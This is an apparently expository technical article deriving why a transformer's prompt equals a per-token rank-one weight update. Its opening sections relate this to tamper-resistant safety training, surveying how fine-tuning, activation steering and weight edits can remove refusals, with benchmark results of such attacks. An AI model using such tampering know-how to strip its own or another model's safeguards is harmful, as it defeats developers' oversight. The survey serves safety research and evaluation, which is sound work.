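# Prompts as implicit weight changes, and what this means for tamper-resistant safety training

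## The three places where a model's behaviour can be changed

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set by training, and on its context, which is all the text it is currently processing, including instructions, examples, documents and its own output so far. When a model is given a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task in its prompt, it will often continue the pattern correctly, although its weights haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and many have long suspected that it resembles ordinary training, even though people usually think of the weights as storing what the model has learned and the prompt as putting it to use.

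Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a transformer block, the repeating unit of most current language models, computes the same output with a prompt as it would without the prompt if its weights were changed in a small, specific way. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to the designs behind models such as Gemma and Llama, and to whole networks, with a new weight change for each token. Dherin and colleagues call the change implicit because the model's weights don't actually change in ordinary use.

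Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, keeps the weights on its own servers, and lets the public send the model any prompt. The developer describes the safety training as protected from tampering because nobody outside can edit the weights. But the theorem implies that every customer's prompt acts as a weight change, so it is no longer obvious what the developer has protected. Working that out requires some knowledge of what happens inside a transformer, and a definition of "tamper-resistant" precise enough that a claim could fail to meet it.

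### Inside one transformer block

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls each token's running vector the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. For example, gpt-oss-120b has 36 blocks and a stream of 2,880 numbers per token (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

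Each block contains an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, the MLP. Attention moves information between tokens through several heads working in parallel. For token $i$, each head assigns a share $A_{ij}$ to every token $j$ up to and including $i$, then outputs the sum $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, where $x_j$ is the stream at token $j$ and $W_O$ and $W_V$ are weight matrices. The shares depend on what the tokens contain, so a different prompt produces a different sum.

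The MLP has no view of other tokens. It applies the same calculation to each token's vector separately, in its simplest version

$$\text{MLP}(v) = W_2\,\text{act}(W_1 v + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are vectors of weights and "act" is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number. Most of a large model's weights sit here. In gpt-oss-120b the MLPs hold 114.71 billion of 116.83 billion parameters and attention holds 0.96 billion. (That model has 128 alternative MLPs, called experts, in every block, and uses four of them for any one token.)

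Leaving out some rescaling steps, the whole block works as follows for a token with stream vector $x$ and context $C$:

$$v_C = x + \text{Attn}(C, x), \qquad \text{output} = v_C + \text{MLP}(v_C).$$

The context appears only in the first equation, so the vector $v_C$ that reaches the MLP already contains everything the prompt contributes in this block. Without the prompt, the MLP would receive some other vector $v$. The equivalence theorem comes from attributing the difference between $v_C$ and $v$ to the MLP's weights instead of to the prompt.

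### Matrices, outer products and rank

A weight matrix $W$ turns one vector into another. Each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, and one row of the matrix holds the weights for that sum. A square matrix acting on a 2,880-number stream has about 8.3 million entries, and in general every input direction affects every output direction.

The simplest change one can make to such a matrix is to add an outer product. Take two vectors $a$ and $b$ and form the matrix $ba^\top$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $b_i a_j$. Applied to an input $x$, it gives

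$$(ba^\top)x = (a \cdot x)\,b.$$

The matrix $ba^\top$ multiplies $b$ by the dot product of $a$ and $x$. With $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 3)$, the input $(2, 5)$ gives $(0, 6)$, and the input $(0, 5)$ gives $(0, 0)$. The change is called "rank-one" because it depends on a single input direction and moves the output along a single line. An input at right angles to $a$ gives the same output from $W + ba^\top$ as from $W$. A rank-$r$ change is a sum of $r$ outer products that cannot be written with fewer, and people call it low-rank when $r$ is far below the size of the matrix. A rank-one change to the 2,880-wide matrix takes 5,760 numbers to write down.

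Low-rank weight changes were a standard engineering tool well before anyone proved theorems about prompts. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze a model's original matrix $W_0$ and trained only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$. A developer can keep this pair, called a LoRA adapter, in a separate file and swap it in and out, or add $BA$ into $W_0$ permanently without slowing the model. For GPT-3, whose matrices have full rank up to 12,288, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice. At rank four, the file for a new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. *LoRA Without Regret*, a later study by the AI company Thinking Machines, compared adapters with full fine-tuning more systematically. Adapters fell behind on datasets too large for their capacity, but in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems even rank one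 matched full fine-tuning. The company attributes this to how little information such training supplies. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield perhaps 320,000 bits, while a rank-one adapter for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model has about three million parameters. A prompt's implicit weight change also has rank one, but that is no reason to expect its effect to be small.

### Context, activations and weights

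Developers and attackers can change a finished model's behaviour through its context, its activations or its weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) tests all three routes on the same models, with five attacks on the input text, two on internal vectors and four on the weights.

Anyone who can chat with a model can change its behaviour by putting different text in its context. The effect lasts only while that text stays there.

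Activations are the vectors that the model computes while producing its answer, including the residual stream. Every prompt changes them indirectly, but a person who controls the program running the model can also change them directly. The most common method is to add a steering vector, a fixed vector that shifts the residual stream in the same direction each time. This doesn't change the stored weights, and the effect ends when the program stops adding the vector.

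A weight change persists in the file and all its copies. The usual way to make one is fine-tuning, which continues the training on new examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also lists pruning (deleting weights), merging two models, editing particular facts, and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision).

What a user can change depends mostly on how the developer releases the model. Users of a hosted model, which runs on its provider's machines, can normally change only the context, while users of an open-weight model can download it and change its weights and internal states too. Some providers also sell fine-tuning, where the customer uploads examples and the provider trains and hosts the altered model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) treats attacks on weights and internal states as a problem only for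 open-weight models, which is too narrow in the case of weights. Che and colleagues count models that can be fine-tuned through such services, along with any whose weights leak, among those open to tampering. They cite work from 2023 in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples broke the refusals of GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI never released.

Release also differs from hosting in that nobody can undo it. Casper and colleagues point to OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which the company withdrew after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, and people were downloading that model more than three million times a month.

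### Safety fine-tuning

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, gives the model abilities but does little to determine how it uses them. In safety fine-tuning, which comes next, the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests and otherwise behave acceptably, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or by training directly on pairs of better and worse answers. For the gpt-oss models, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI aimed to make the models refuse a wide range of content, resist jailbreaks (prompts built to get around refusals), and follow the system's instructions over the user's when the two conflict.

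All of this training changes the model's weights. If $W$ is a matrix after pretraining and $W + \Delta W$ is the same matrix after safety fine-tuning, then subtracting $\Delta W$ removes the safety training completely. An attacker rarely knows $\Delta W$, but can use further fine-tuning to find a change that has a similar effect. OpenAI warns in its model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the released weights to get past refusals, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access.

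OpenAI then simulated an attack by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b to make it as dangerous as it could in biology and cyberattacks. Its safety advisers concluded that the altered model still fell short of the company's "High" capability threshold in both fields. This finding is about the model's capabilities and would hold even if the model no longer refused any request, so anyone who claims that a safeguard survives needs to specify which property is supposed to survive.

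### Tamper resistance as a game with a budget

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, set the problem up as a game. The defender releases a model that scores well on a safety measure and on a measure of general ability. The attacker, who has the weights and a limited amount of computing power, alters the model to push the safety score down. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, add a threshold: the defender picks a measure of harmfulness $h$ and a maximum acceptable value $\phi$. Put together and stated for changes of any kind, the definition is short. A model $M$ is tamper-resistant if

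$$h(M_a) \le \phi \quad \text{for every change } a \in A \text{ with } \text{cost}(a) \le B,$$

where $M_a$ is the model with the change in force, $A$ is the set of changes open to the attacker, and $B$ is the attacker's budget.

The definition includes a budget because an attacker who can change the weights without limit can replace the model with a different one. Tamirisa and colleagues assume the attacker won't spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining, since that money could train an unprotected model from scratch, and they suggest 500 steps of fine-tuning as a reasonable limit. Rosati and colleagues distinguish strong resistance, which holds for any number of training steps, from weak resistance, which only makes the attack take more steps than the attacker's budget allows. Casper and colleagues doubt that more than weak resistance is possible, because enough fine-tuning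 on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

Researchers also haven't settled on how to measure the difficulty of an attack. They have used tokens, training steps, computing power and human effort, which can give very different impressions. Casper and colleagues note that a few thousand steps of fine-tuning sounds like a serious obstacle but may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also observe that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while outside testers have so far confirmed resistance to only several hundred training steps.

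Both the defender and the attacker need to keep the model useful. A defender could resist every attack by overwriting the weights with noise, as Tamirisa and colleagues remark, but the model would be useless. Similarly, an attacker could damage the model until it agreed to every request but could no longer understand any of them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Even with this limit, at least one of nine attacks succeeded on each of the 21 open-weight models tested, with a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

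Most of the confusion comes from $A$, the set of allowed changes. Tamirisa and colleagues use "tampering" for changes to weights and explicitly exclude jailbreak prompts. Che and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues include changes to activations. Rosati and colleagues consider only supervised fine-tuning, setting aside direct editing of weights and attacks by reinforcement learning. A model could therefore meet one of these definitions and fail another. For example, Che and colleagues tested a Llama model that had undergone training to remove hazardous biology knowledge. It scored 26% on a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%. The best prompt attack raised its score to 28%, while the best attack on activations or weights raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. The model was robust to those prompts but not to changes to its activations or weights, so a developer's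 claim that its safety training is tamper-resistant can't be assessed until $A$ is specified.

Even when $A$ is named, the claim is hard to check, because the definition covers every allowed change and nobody can try them all. With the 201,088 tokens in gpt-oss's vocabulary, there are around $10^{106}$ prompts of twenty tokens. Tests can find a failure, but a model that passes them may still fail under a change nobody tried.

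The equivalence theorems bear directly on $A$. Safety work has generally treated prompts, activation edits and weight edits as separate sets with separate defences, but the theorems assign a weight change to each prompt. If each weight change also had a matching prompt, and if one weight change could stand in for a prompt across all tokens, then resistance to one kind of change would amount to resistance to the others. An attacker who was locked out of the weights could then get the same effect by writing a prompt. But Goldwaser and colleagues construct a new weight change for every token, including each token the model has just produced, whereas someone who edits a weight file edits it once for all later questions. Budgets don't carry over simply either. A prompt takes zero steps of fine-tuning, yet its corresponding weight change has a definite size, so a budget counted in steps would treat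 the prompt quite differently from a budget counted in size. Whether the equivalences merge the three sets into one, or only show where they overlap, depends on these conditions.

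## How a prompt acts as a rank-one change to the weights

The equivalence theorem takes only a few lines of algebra to prove, because a prompt reaches the MLP only through the vector $v_C$, which the MLP first multiplies by a weight matrix. Dherin and colleagues prove the theorem for any layer that can run with or without a context, followed by any network that starts with a matrix multiplication. Attention is one such layer, and the proof does not depend on how attention works internally.

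### Deriving the update

Let $x$ be the current token and $C$ the context before it. Write $A(C,x)$ for the vector that reaches the MLP when the context is present, and $A(x)$ for the vector that reaches it when the model reads $x$ alone. (In the block equations these were $v_C$ and $v$.) Only the MLP's first step, which turns its input $z$ into $Wz + b$, matters for the proof, so call everything after it $f$:

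$$\text{MLP}(z) = f(Wz + b).$$

The block's last step, adding the MLP's input back in, is easier to handle once the basic result is in place.

The context changes the MLP's input by the shift

$$d = A(C,x) - A(x).$$

Now remove the context and look for a matrix $M$ that makes up for the loss when we add it to $W$. It is enough for the two computations to agree just before $f$:

$$(W + M)\,A(x) + b = W A(C,x) + b.$$

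The bias cancels. Since $A(C,x) = A(x) + d$, the term $WA(x)$ cancels too, which leaves

$$M A(x) = W d.$$

So $M$ has to turn one particular vector, $A(x)$, into another particular vector, $Wd$. What it does to every other vector is still open. An outer product can do this, because $(Wd)A(x)^\top$ applied to $A(x)$ gives $Wd$ multiplied by $|A(x)|^2$. Dividing by that number gives the update:

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W d)\,A(x)^\top}{|A(x)|^2}.$$

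Substituting it back confirms that it works:

$$(W + \Delta W)A(x) = WA(x) + Wd\,\frac{A(x)^\top A(x)}{|A(x)|^2} = W(A(x) + d) = WA(C,x).$$

The function $f$ receives the same input in both cases, so its output is the same whatever $f$ is. This equality is exact, and it holds for any prompt and any model weights, even random ones, as long as $A(x)$ isn't the zero vector.

The same formula works for removing only part of the context. For example, removing some worked examples but keeping the instructions means replacing $A(x)$ with the vector that attention produces from the instructions and the token together.

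### Why the update is the smallest one

Many other matrices satisfy $MA(x) = Wd$. Dherin and colleagues pick the one with the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. To find it, they minimise $\tfrac12\|M\|^2$ subject to the condition, using a vector $\lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers:

$$\mathcal{L}(M,\lambda) = \tfrac12\|M\|^2 + \lambda^\top\big(Wd - MA(x)\big).$$

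Setting the derivative with respect to $M$ to zero gives $M = \lambda A(x)^\top$, which is an outer product. The condition then forces $\lambda = Wd/|A(x)|^2$, which gives the update above. The squared norm is strictly convex, so this is the only minimum. The update's rank-one form therefore follows from the minimisation and doesn't have to be assumed.

There is also a geometric way to see it. Any other solution equals $\Delta W + N$ for some matrix $N$ with $NA(x) = 0$. Every row of $\Delta W$ is a multiple of $A(x)$, and every row of $N$ is at right angles to $A(x)$, so the squared norms simply add:

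$$\|\Delta W + N\|^2 = \|\Delta W\|^2 + \|N\|^2.$$

Adding $N$ makes the change bigger and does nothing for this token.

The update is an outer product with $A(x)$, so it has no effect on inputs orthogonal to $A(x)$ and affects any other input in proportion to that input's component along $A(x)$.

The norm of the update is $|Wd|/|A(x)|$, which doesn't include the prompt's length. A single word that changes the attention output a lot therefore gives a larger update than a long document that barely changes it.

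This update is the smallest only among those that make the two computations match before $f$, as Dherin and colleagues require. Since $f$ can send different inputs to the same output, a still smaller matrix might give the same final answer, but they set that wider problem aside as intractable. The update is also not the only rank-one matrix that works. For any vector $w$ that isn't at right angles to $A(x)$, the matrix $(Wd)w^\top/(w\cdot A(x))$ has rank one and reproduces the context's effect on this token, and $w = A(x)$ gives the smallest such matrix. A prompt therefore corresponds to a family of weight changes that have the same effect on the current token but can have different effects on other inputs.

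### An example in two dimensions

Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A(x) = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A(C,x) = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

With the context, the multiplication gives $WA(C,x) = (1,2)$. Without it, the result is $(1,0)$. The shift is $d = (0,1)$, so $Wd = (0,2)$, and $|A(x)|^2 = 1$. The update is

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

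The new matrix maps $A(x) = (1,0)$ to $(1,2)$, the same output the original matrix gave with the context. The context had put a 1 in the second entry of the input, and the original matrix $W$ doubled it. The new matrix produces the same 2 from the first entry, which is already 1 without the context.

The example also shows why the update is minimal. Because $A(x)$ has a zero in its second slot, the condition fixes only the first column of the added matrix, which must be $(0,2)$. Putting $(5,7)$ in the second column would still give $(1,2)$ for this token, but it would raise the norm from 2 to about 8.8. With zeros in that column, the input $(0,1)$ gives $(0,2)$ both before and after the change.

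Suppose a second token $x'$ follows the same context, with $A(x') = (0,1)$ and $A(C,x') = (1,1)$. The output with the context should be $(1,2)$, but the matrix we just built gives $(0,2)$, the same as without the prompt. Applying the formula to $x'$ gives a different update, with rows $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. Both $d$ and $A(x)$ depend on the token, so in general each token needs its own update. A single lasting update therefore has to be an approximation. *PatchKV* (2026), for example, fits one update per block to a set of reference questions about a long context.

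### Residual connections, gates and normalisation

The full block computes $v_C + \text{MLP}(v_C)$, and the rank-one update corrects only the second term. Without the context, the first term is $v$ instead of $v_C$, so the output is still off by $d$. Dherin and colleagues fix this by adding $d$ to the MLP's final bias, which amounts to adding a steering vector chosen for that one token.

Gemma and Llama don't have that bias. They also normalise vectors before the MLP, and their MLPs use gates. In a gated MLP, two matrices are applied to the same input, and the model multiplies the results entry by entry. Goldwaser and colleagues cover all these designs with two definitions. A function is input-controllable if, for any two nonzero inputs, some change to its weights makes it return for one input what it used to return for the other. It is output-controllable if, for any nonzero input and any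 vector, some change to its weights adds that vector to its output for that input.

An exact update exists if the MLP consists of an input-controllable inner function and an output-controllable outer function, and the activations aren't zero. The first step of the proof changes the inner weights so that the inner function returns for $v$ what it returned for $v_C$. The outer function then receives the right input, but the block's output is still short by exactly $v_C - v$. The second step changes the outer weights so that they add this difference.

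For Gemma, let $z$ and $z_C$ be the normalised versions of $v$ and $v_C$. The two input matrices each get a rank-one update of the familiar kind:

$$\Delta W_{\text{gate}} = \frac{W_{\text{gate}}(z_C - z)z^\top}{|z|^2}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{up}} = \frac{W_{\text{up}}(z_C - z)z^\top}{|z|^2}.$$

After the MLP, Gemma normalises the result again and multiplies each entry by a learned number from a scale vector $m$. If $h$ is the normalised result before scaling, the block's output with the context is $v_C + m \odot h$, where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Without the context, the model can produce the same output if each entry of $m$ changes by

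$$\Delta m_i = \frac{(v_C - v)_i}{h_i}.$$

This requires every $h_i$ to be nonzero, and a value close to zero makes $\Delta m_i$ very large, which causes problems in practice. The scale vector also multiplies every later output regardless of the input's direction, so only the matrix changes in Gemma are selective in the way a rank-one update is.

Other designs need a different correction at the output:

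| Last part of the block | Example | Change that adds the missing $v_C - v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bias vector | original transformer | add $v_C - v$ to the bias |
| Weight matrix with input $y$ | Llama, Falcon | rank-one update $(v_C - v)y^\top/\lvert y\rvert^2$ |
| Scale vector after normalisation | Gemma | divide $v_C - v$ by $h$, entry by entry |
| Several experts with gate values summing to $S$ | Mixtral | add $(v_C - v)/S$ to each active expert's output |
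| MLP running in parallel with attention | GPT-J | change the output weights only, since the context never reaches the MLP's input |

Goldwaser and colleagues found that the construction fails for one design, in which a block normalises the MLP's output and has no trainable scale vector afterwards. The output's length is then at most $\sqrt{n}$ times the largest fixed scale value, where $n$ is the number of entries, so two outputs can differ by at most twice that. With 2,880 entries and a scale of one, that difference is at most about 107. The shift that attention produces can be made arbitrarily long by scaling up the weights that feed it, and once it exceeds this limit, no change to the MLP's weights can make up for it. Goldwaser and colleagues say that no real-world model uses this design, so the exception does little to limit the theorem. It does show that the result depends on which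 parts of the architecture are trainable and where they are.

### From one block to a whole model

The result extends to many blocks by induction. The first block receives the token's embedding, which is the same with and without the context. Patching that block makes its output the same too, so the second block also receives the same input in both runs and can be patched the same way. Repeating this through the last block makes the final output identical. For a model with 36 blocks, the weight change therefore consists of 36 sets of changes, each with at least one rank-one matrix.

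In practice, Goldwaser and colleagues first run the model with the full context and record each block's output. Then they go through the blocks again without the context, computing each patch from the output of the patched block below it. Each patch therefore corrects any small numerical error from the block below.

In theory, changing the last block alone could make up for the entire context. When Goldwaser and colleagues tried this, the result was inaccurate, but patching only the last few blocks worked well. Starting from earlier blocks gave smaller changes overall. They describe the equations as heavily underdetermined, with infinitely many updates that give the same output, and say they chose theirs because it was low-rank, spread out and confined to matrices where possible.

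In its simplest form, the theorem is about the last token, which determines the next word. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended it to the other positions. They showed that a block's output at any position equals its output for the final token alone, with a rank-one update specific to that position. All these updates share an input direction but differ in the output they add. The proof covers blocks after the first and blocks that normalise before attention and before the MLP, but it still relies on the bias that Gemma and Llama lack. It also covers only one step of text generation.

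### Numerical checks

The identity is exact, but computers round numbers, and a model with many layers could magnify the rounding errors until the identity was useless. Dherin and colleagues tested this on a 10-layer transformer with a stream of only 32 numbers per token. They had trained it to predict a random linear function's output for a new input, given a prompt listing other inputs and their outputs. Over 100 test tasks, each block's output in the patched model without the context matched its output in the original model with the context to about $10^{-6}$. Innocenti and Achour found a similarly close match at every block of a 5-layer model on the same kind of task.

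Goldwaser and colleagues ran the check on Gemma 3, a language model in practical use. In one test, they prompted the one-billion-parameter version to write a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars as a slightly annoyed robot. The original model answered the prompt as usual. The patched model received no context except a new set of patches at each step, computed from the prompt and the words produced so far. If the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers recorded the disagreement and continued with the original model's token, so that the next comparison started from the same text.

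With 32-bit numbers, every token matched. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, the match rate fell to 87.5% because the update divided by small values of $h_i$. Goldwaser and colleagues then used a more stable update, which first computes the output of the MLP's last matrix that, once normalised and scaled, comes closest to the target. A rank-one change to that matrix produces most of the required change in output, and the scale vector makes up the small remainder. This raised the match rate in bfloat16 to 100%. Falcon, which has no normalisation after the MLP, matched fully in bfloat16 without the fix.

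The experiments also included an image as context, using the four-billion-parameter Gemma, and several other text prompts. One prompt was a request for exactly twenty words on the meaning of life without the letter "e". The original model did not follow the constraint, and the patched model closely reproduced its output. This is expected, because the patches replicate the context's effect on the model, even when the context fails to produce the requested behavior.

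These are good tests of the arithmetic, but they don't show whether a patch can replace a prompt in practice. Computing the patches for each token required first running the original model on the full prompt, which already gives the answer the patch reproduces.

### The claim that in-context learning is gradient descent

Researchers had suggested several years earlier that prompts act like weight changes. They had also made the stronger claim that the model trains itself on the examples in its prompt. The standard way to train a network is gradient descent, which means measuring the error on some examples, calculating which change to the weights would reduce it fastest, and taking a small step in that direction.

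von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave the clearest version. Suppose the prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and we want a matrix $W$ with $Wx_i \approx y_i$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size $\eta$, changes $W$ by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top.$$

This is a sum of outer products, one for each example. Attention can produce a sum of the same form. For each earlier token, an attention head computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and it compares the keys with a query $q$ from the current token. Normally a function called softmax turns these comparisons into positive shares that add up to one. If we leave softmax out, which gives what is known as linear attention, the head's output is

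$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)q.$$

If the weights make $k_i$ equal to $x_i$ and $v_i$ equal to the error $Wx_i - y_i$, the two sums are equal up to a constant, so one attention layer performs one step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on random regression problems and found that training produced almost exactly this solution. They expected their findings to explain only a limited part of what larger transformers do.

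In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to language models and called in-context learning "implicit finetuning". They too dropped softmax for the derivation. They tested the idea on six text classification tasks by giving two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, the same examples either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. Prompting corrected more than 85% of the wrong answers that fine-tuning corrected. The two methods also moved the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, against roughly zero for random vectors. But their accuracies often differed widely. On one sentiment task the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning on them and 92.7% with them in the prompt, so the prompt had an effect that this fine-tuning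 did not reproduce.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the similarity scores. Dai and colleagues had normalised the attention outputs before subtracting them. Deutch and colleagues showed that under this procedure two unrelated random changes can score 0.25 if they are large enough, which is higher than either average Dai and colleagues had reported. Without the normalisation, untrained models scored about as high as trained ones, even though an untrained model can't learn from examples. Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that in-context learning can affect a layer only through the layers before it, whereas gradient descent adjusts each layer using information from later layers too. A version of gradient descent that doesn't use information from later layers resembled in-context learning more closely, but the scores were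 still low.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that this whole line of argument shows only that some transformer can carry out gradient descent, not that ordinary language models do. The models in the supporting experiments had trained only on sequences of worked examples for one kind of task, whereas language models train on general text. The hand-built weights were also unrealistic. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, and real matrices are far less sparse.

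Shen and colleagues' most direct argument concerns the order of examples. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but language models often answer differently when the examples in a prompt are reordered. They tested this on LLaMA-7B with ten orderings of eight news-classification examples. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning, even when fine-tuning processed the examples one at a time. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent was still an open hypothesis.

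These objections don't apply to the rank-one theorem because it is a weaker claim. It doesn't require linear attention or special weights, and it accounts for the order of the examples, because rearranging them changes $A(C,x)$ and therefore the update. But it doesn't establish equivalence as Shen and colleagues define it. Their definition requires one set of changed weights that matches the prompted model on every test question, and the theorem gives a new set for each token.

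Dherin and colleagues also express their result as gradient descent. If the context's tokens arrive one at a time, the implicit weights move through a sequence $W_0, W_1, W_2, \dots$, and each change is a gradient step on a suitable loss. They note that this form follows from algebra. For any sequence of changes $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$, one can define the loss $-\text{trace}(G_i^\top W)/h$, whose gradient is $-G_i/h$, so a step of size $h$ produces exactly the change $G_i$. Because the loss is constructed from the update, calling the process gradient descent gives no information about what the model is learning. The informative part, in their view, is the content of each step, which measures how much one more token changes the attention output.

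They have some evidence that the steps track a real task. In a one-layer model on the regression problems, the implicit updates and ordinary fine-tuning reduced the error at similar rates and pointed in similar directions. But von Oswald and colleagues had found gradient descent in the same kind of toy setting, so this result doesn't resolve Shen and colleagues' doubts about language models. Another experiment shows that the equivalence explains little on its own. They replaced attention with a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The theorem also applies to this network, but its implicit updates never converged as more examples arrived, while with attention they shrank smoothly towards zero. Both models turn a prompt into a rank-one update, so whatever makes transformers better at learning from examples must come from which update they produce.

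*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) lists the low-rank update as one of several current explanations of in-context learning. The others are gradient descent, Bayesian inference about which task the prompt describes, and induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came after it. The theorem is compatible with most of these. For example, an induction head works by changing the attention output, and any such change has a matching weight update.

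Dherin and colleagues state that the model never computes that update. The update belongs to a different calculation with the same result, which is "never performed on the hardware". To obtain $\Delta W$, someone has to run the model with and without the context and compare the vectors that reach the MLP. In ordinary use, the model runs only with the context.

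## Turning a prompt into a lasting weight change

If someone saved a token patch into a model's weight file and deleted the prompt, the model would give the right output for the token the patch came from, but usually the wrong one for the next token. A lasting edit has to work for every token that could follow the prompt. Dherin and colleagues interpret their formula as suggesting that no single weight change can do this exactly in a general transformer block. Researchers have therefore looked for approximations, architectures that allow an exact change, and ways to train the prompt's effect into the model.

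### How many tokens one matrix can serve

In the earlier two-dimensional example, with $W = \text{diag}(1,2)$, the patch for the token with $A(x) = (1,0)$ did nothing for the token $x'$ with $A(x') = (0,1)$. The first token needed a patch that adds $(0,2)$, and the second needed one that adds $(1,0)$. But one matrix can serve both:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

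If we add a third token $x''$ with $A(x'') = (1,1)$ and $A(C,x'') = (1,2)$, its shift is $(0,1)$, so the patch must add $(0,2)$, but $M$ adds $(1,2)$. No matrix can add the right vector for all three tokens, because $(1,1)$ is the sum of the other two inputs and a matrix always sends a sum of inputs to the sum of their outputs.

The same limit holds in any number of dimensions. The stream in gpt-oss has 2,880 numbers, so one matrix can match up to 2,880 tokens exactly if their vectors are linearly independent, though it may need a rank as high as 2,880. Once it matches 2,880 such tokens, any other token's vector is a linear combination of theirs, so the matrix's output for that token is already fixed. That output would be correct for every token only if the prompt's effect were a linear function of the vector $A(x)$, and there is no reason to expect this with ordinary attention.

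### The least-squares patch

In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) look for a "thought patch", the fixed patch that comes closest to reproducing the instruction's effect on average over a sample of tokens. As in the exact theorem, the patch has a matrix part, which corrects the MLP's input, and a vector part, which restores the shift in the residual stream. For each token $x_i$ in the sample, let $a_i$ be the attention output without the instruction and $d_i$ the shift the instruction causes.

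The vector part minimises $\sum_i |\delta - d_i|^2$, and the solution is the mean of the shifts:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n d_i.$$

The matrix part minimises $\sum_i |Ma_i - Wd_i|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $M\sum_i a_ia_i^\top = \sum_i Wd_i\,a_i^\top$, and so

$$M = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^n Wd_i\,a_i^\top\Big)Z^{-1},\qquad Z = \sum_{i=1}^n a_ia_i^\top.$$

If the vectors $a_i$ form an orthonormal basis, then $Z$ is the identity matrix and $M$ is the sum of the token patches. Otherwise $Z^{-1}$ corrects for the overlap between tokens.

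For the three tokens above, this gives

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M = \begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac13&\tfrac23\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The patch now adds $(-\tfrac13, 2)$, $(\tfrac23, 0)$ and $(\tfrac13, 2)$, but the correct shifts are $(0,2)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$. It is off by a third for every token, whereas the previous matrix was exact for two tokens and off by one for $x''$. The vector part, $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$, isn't the correct shift for any of them.

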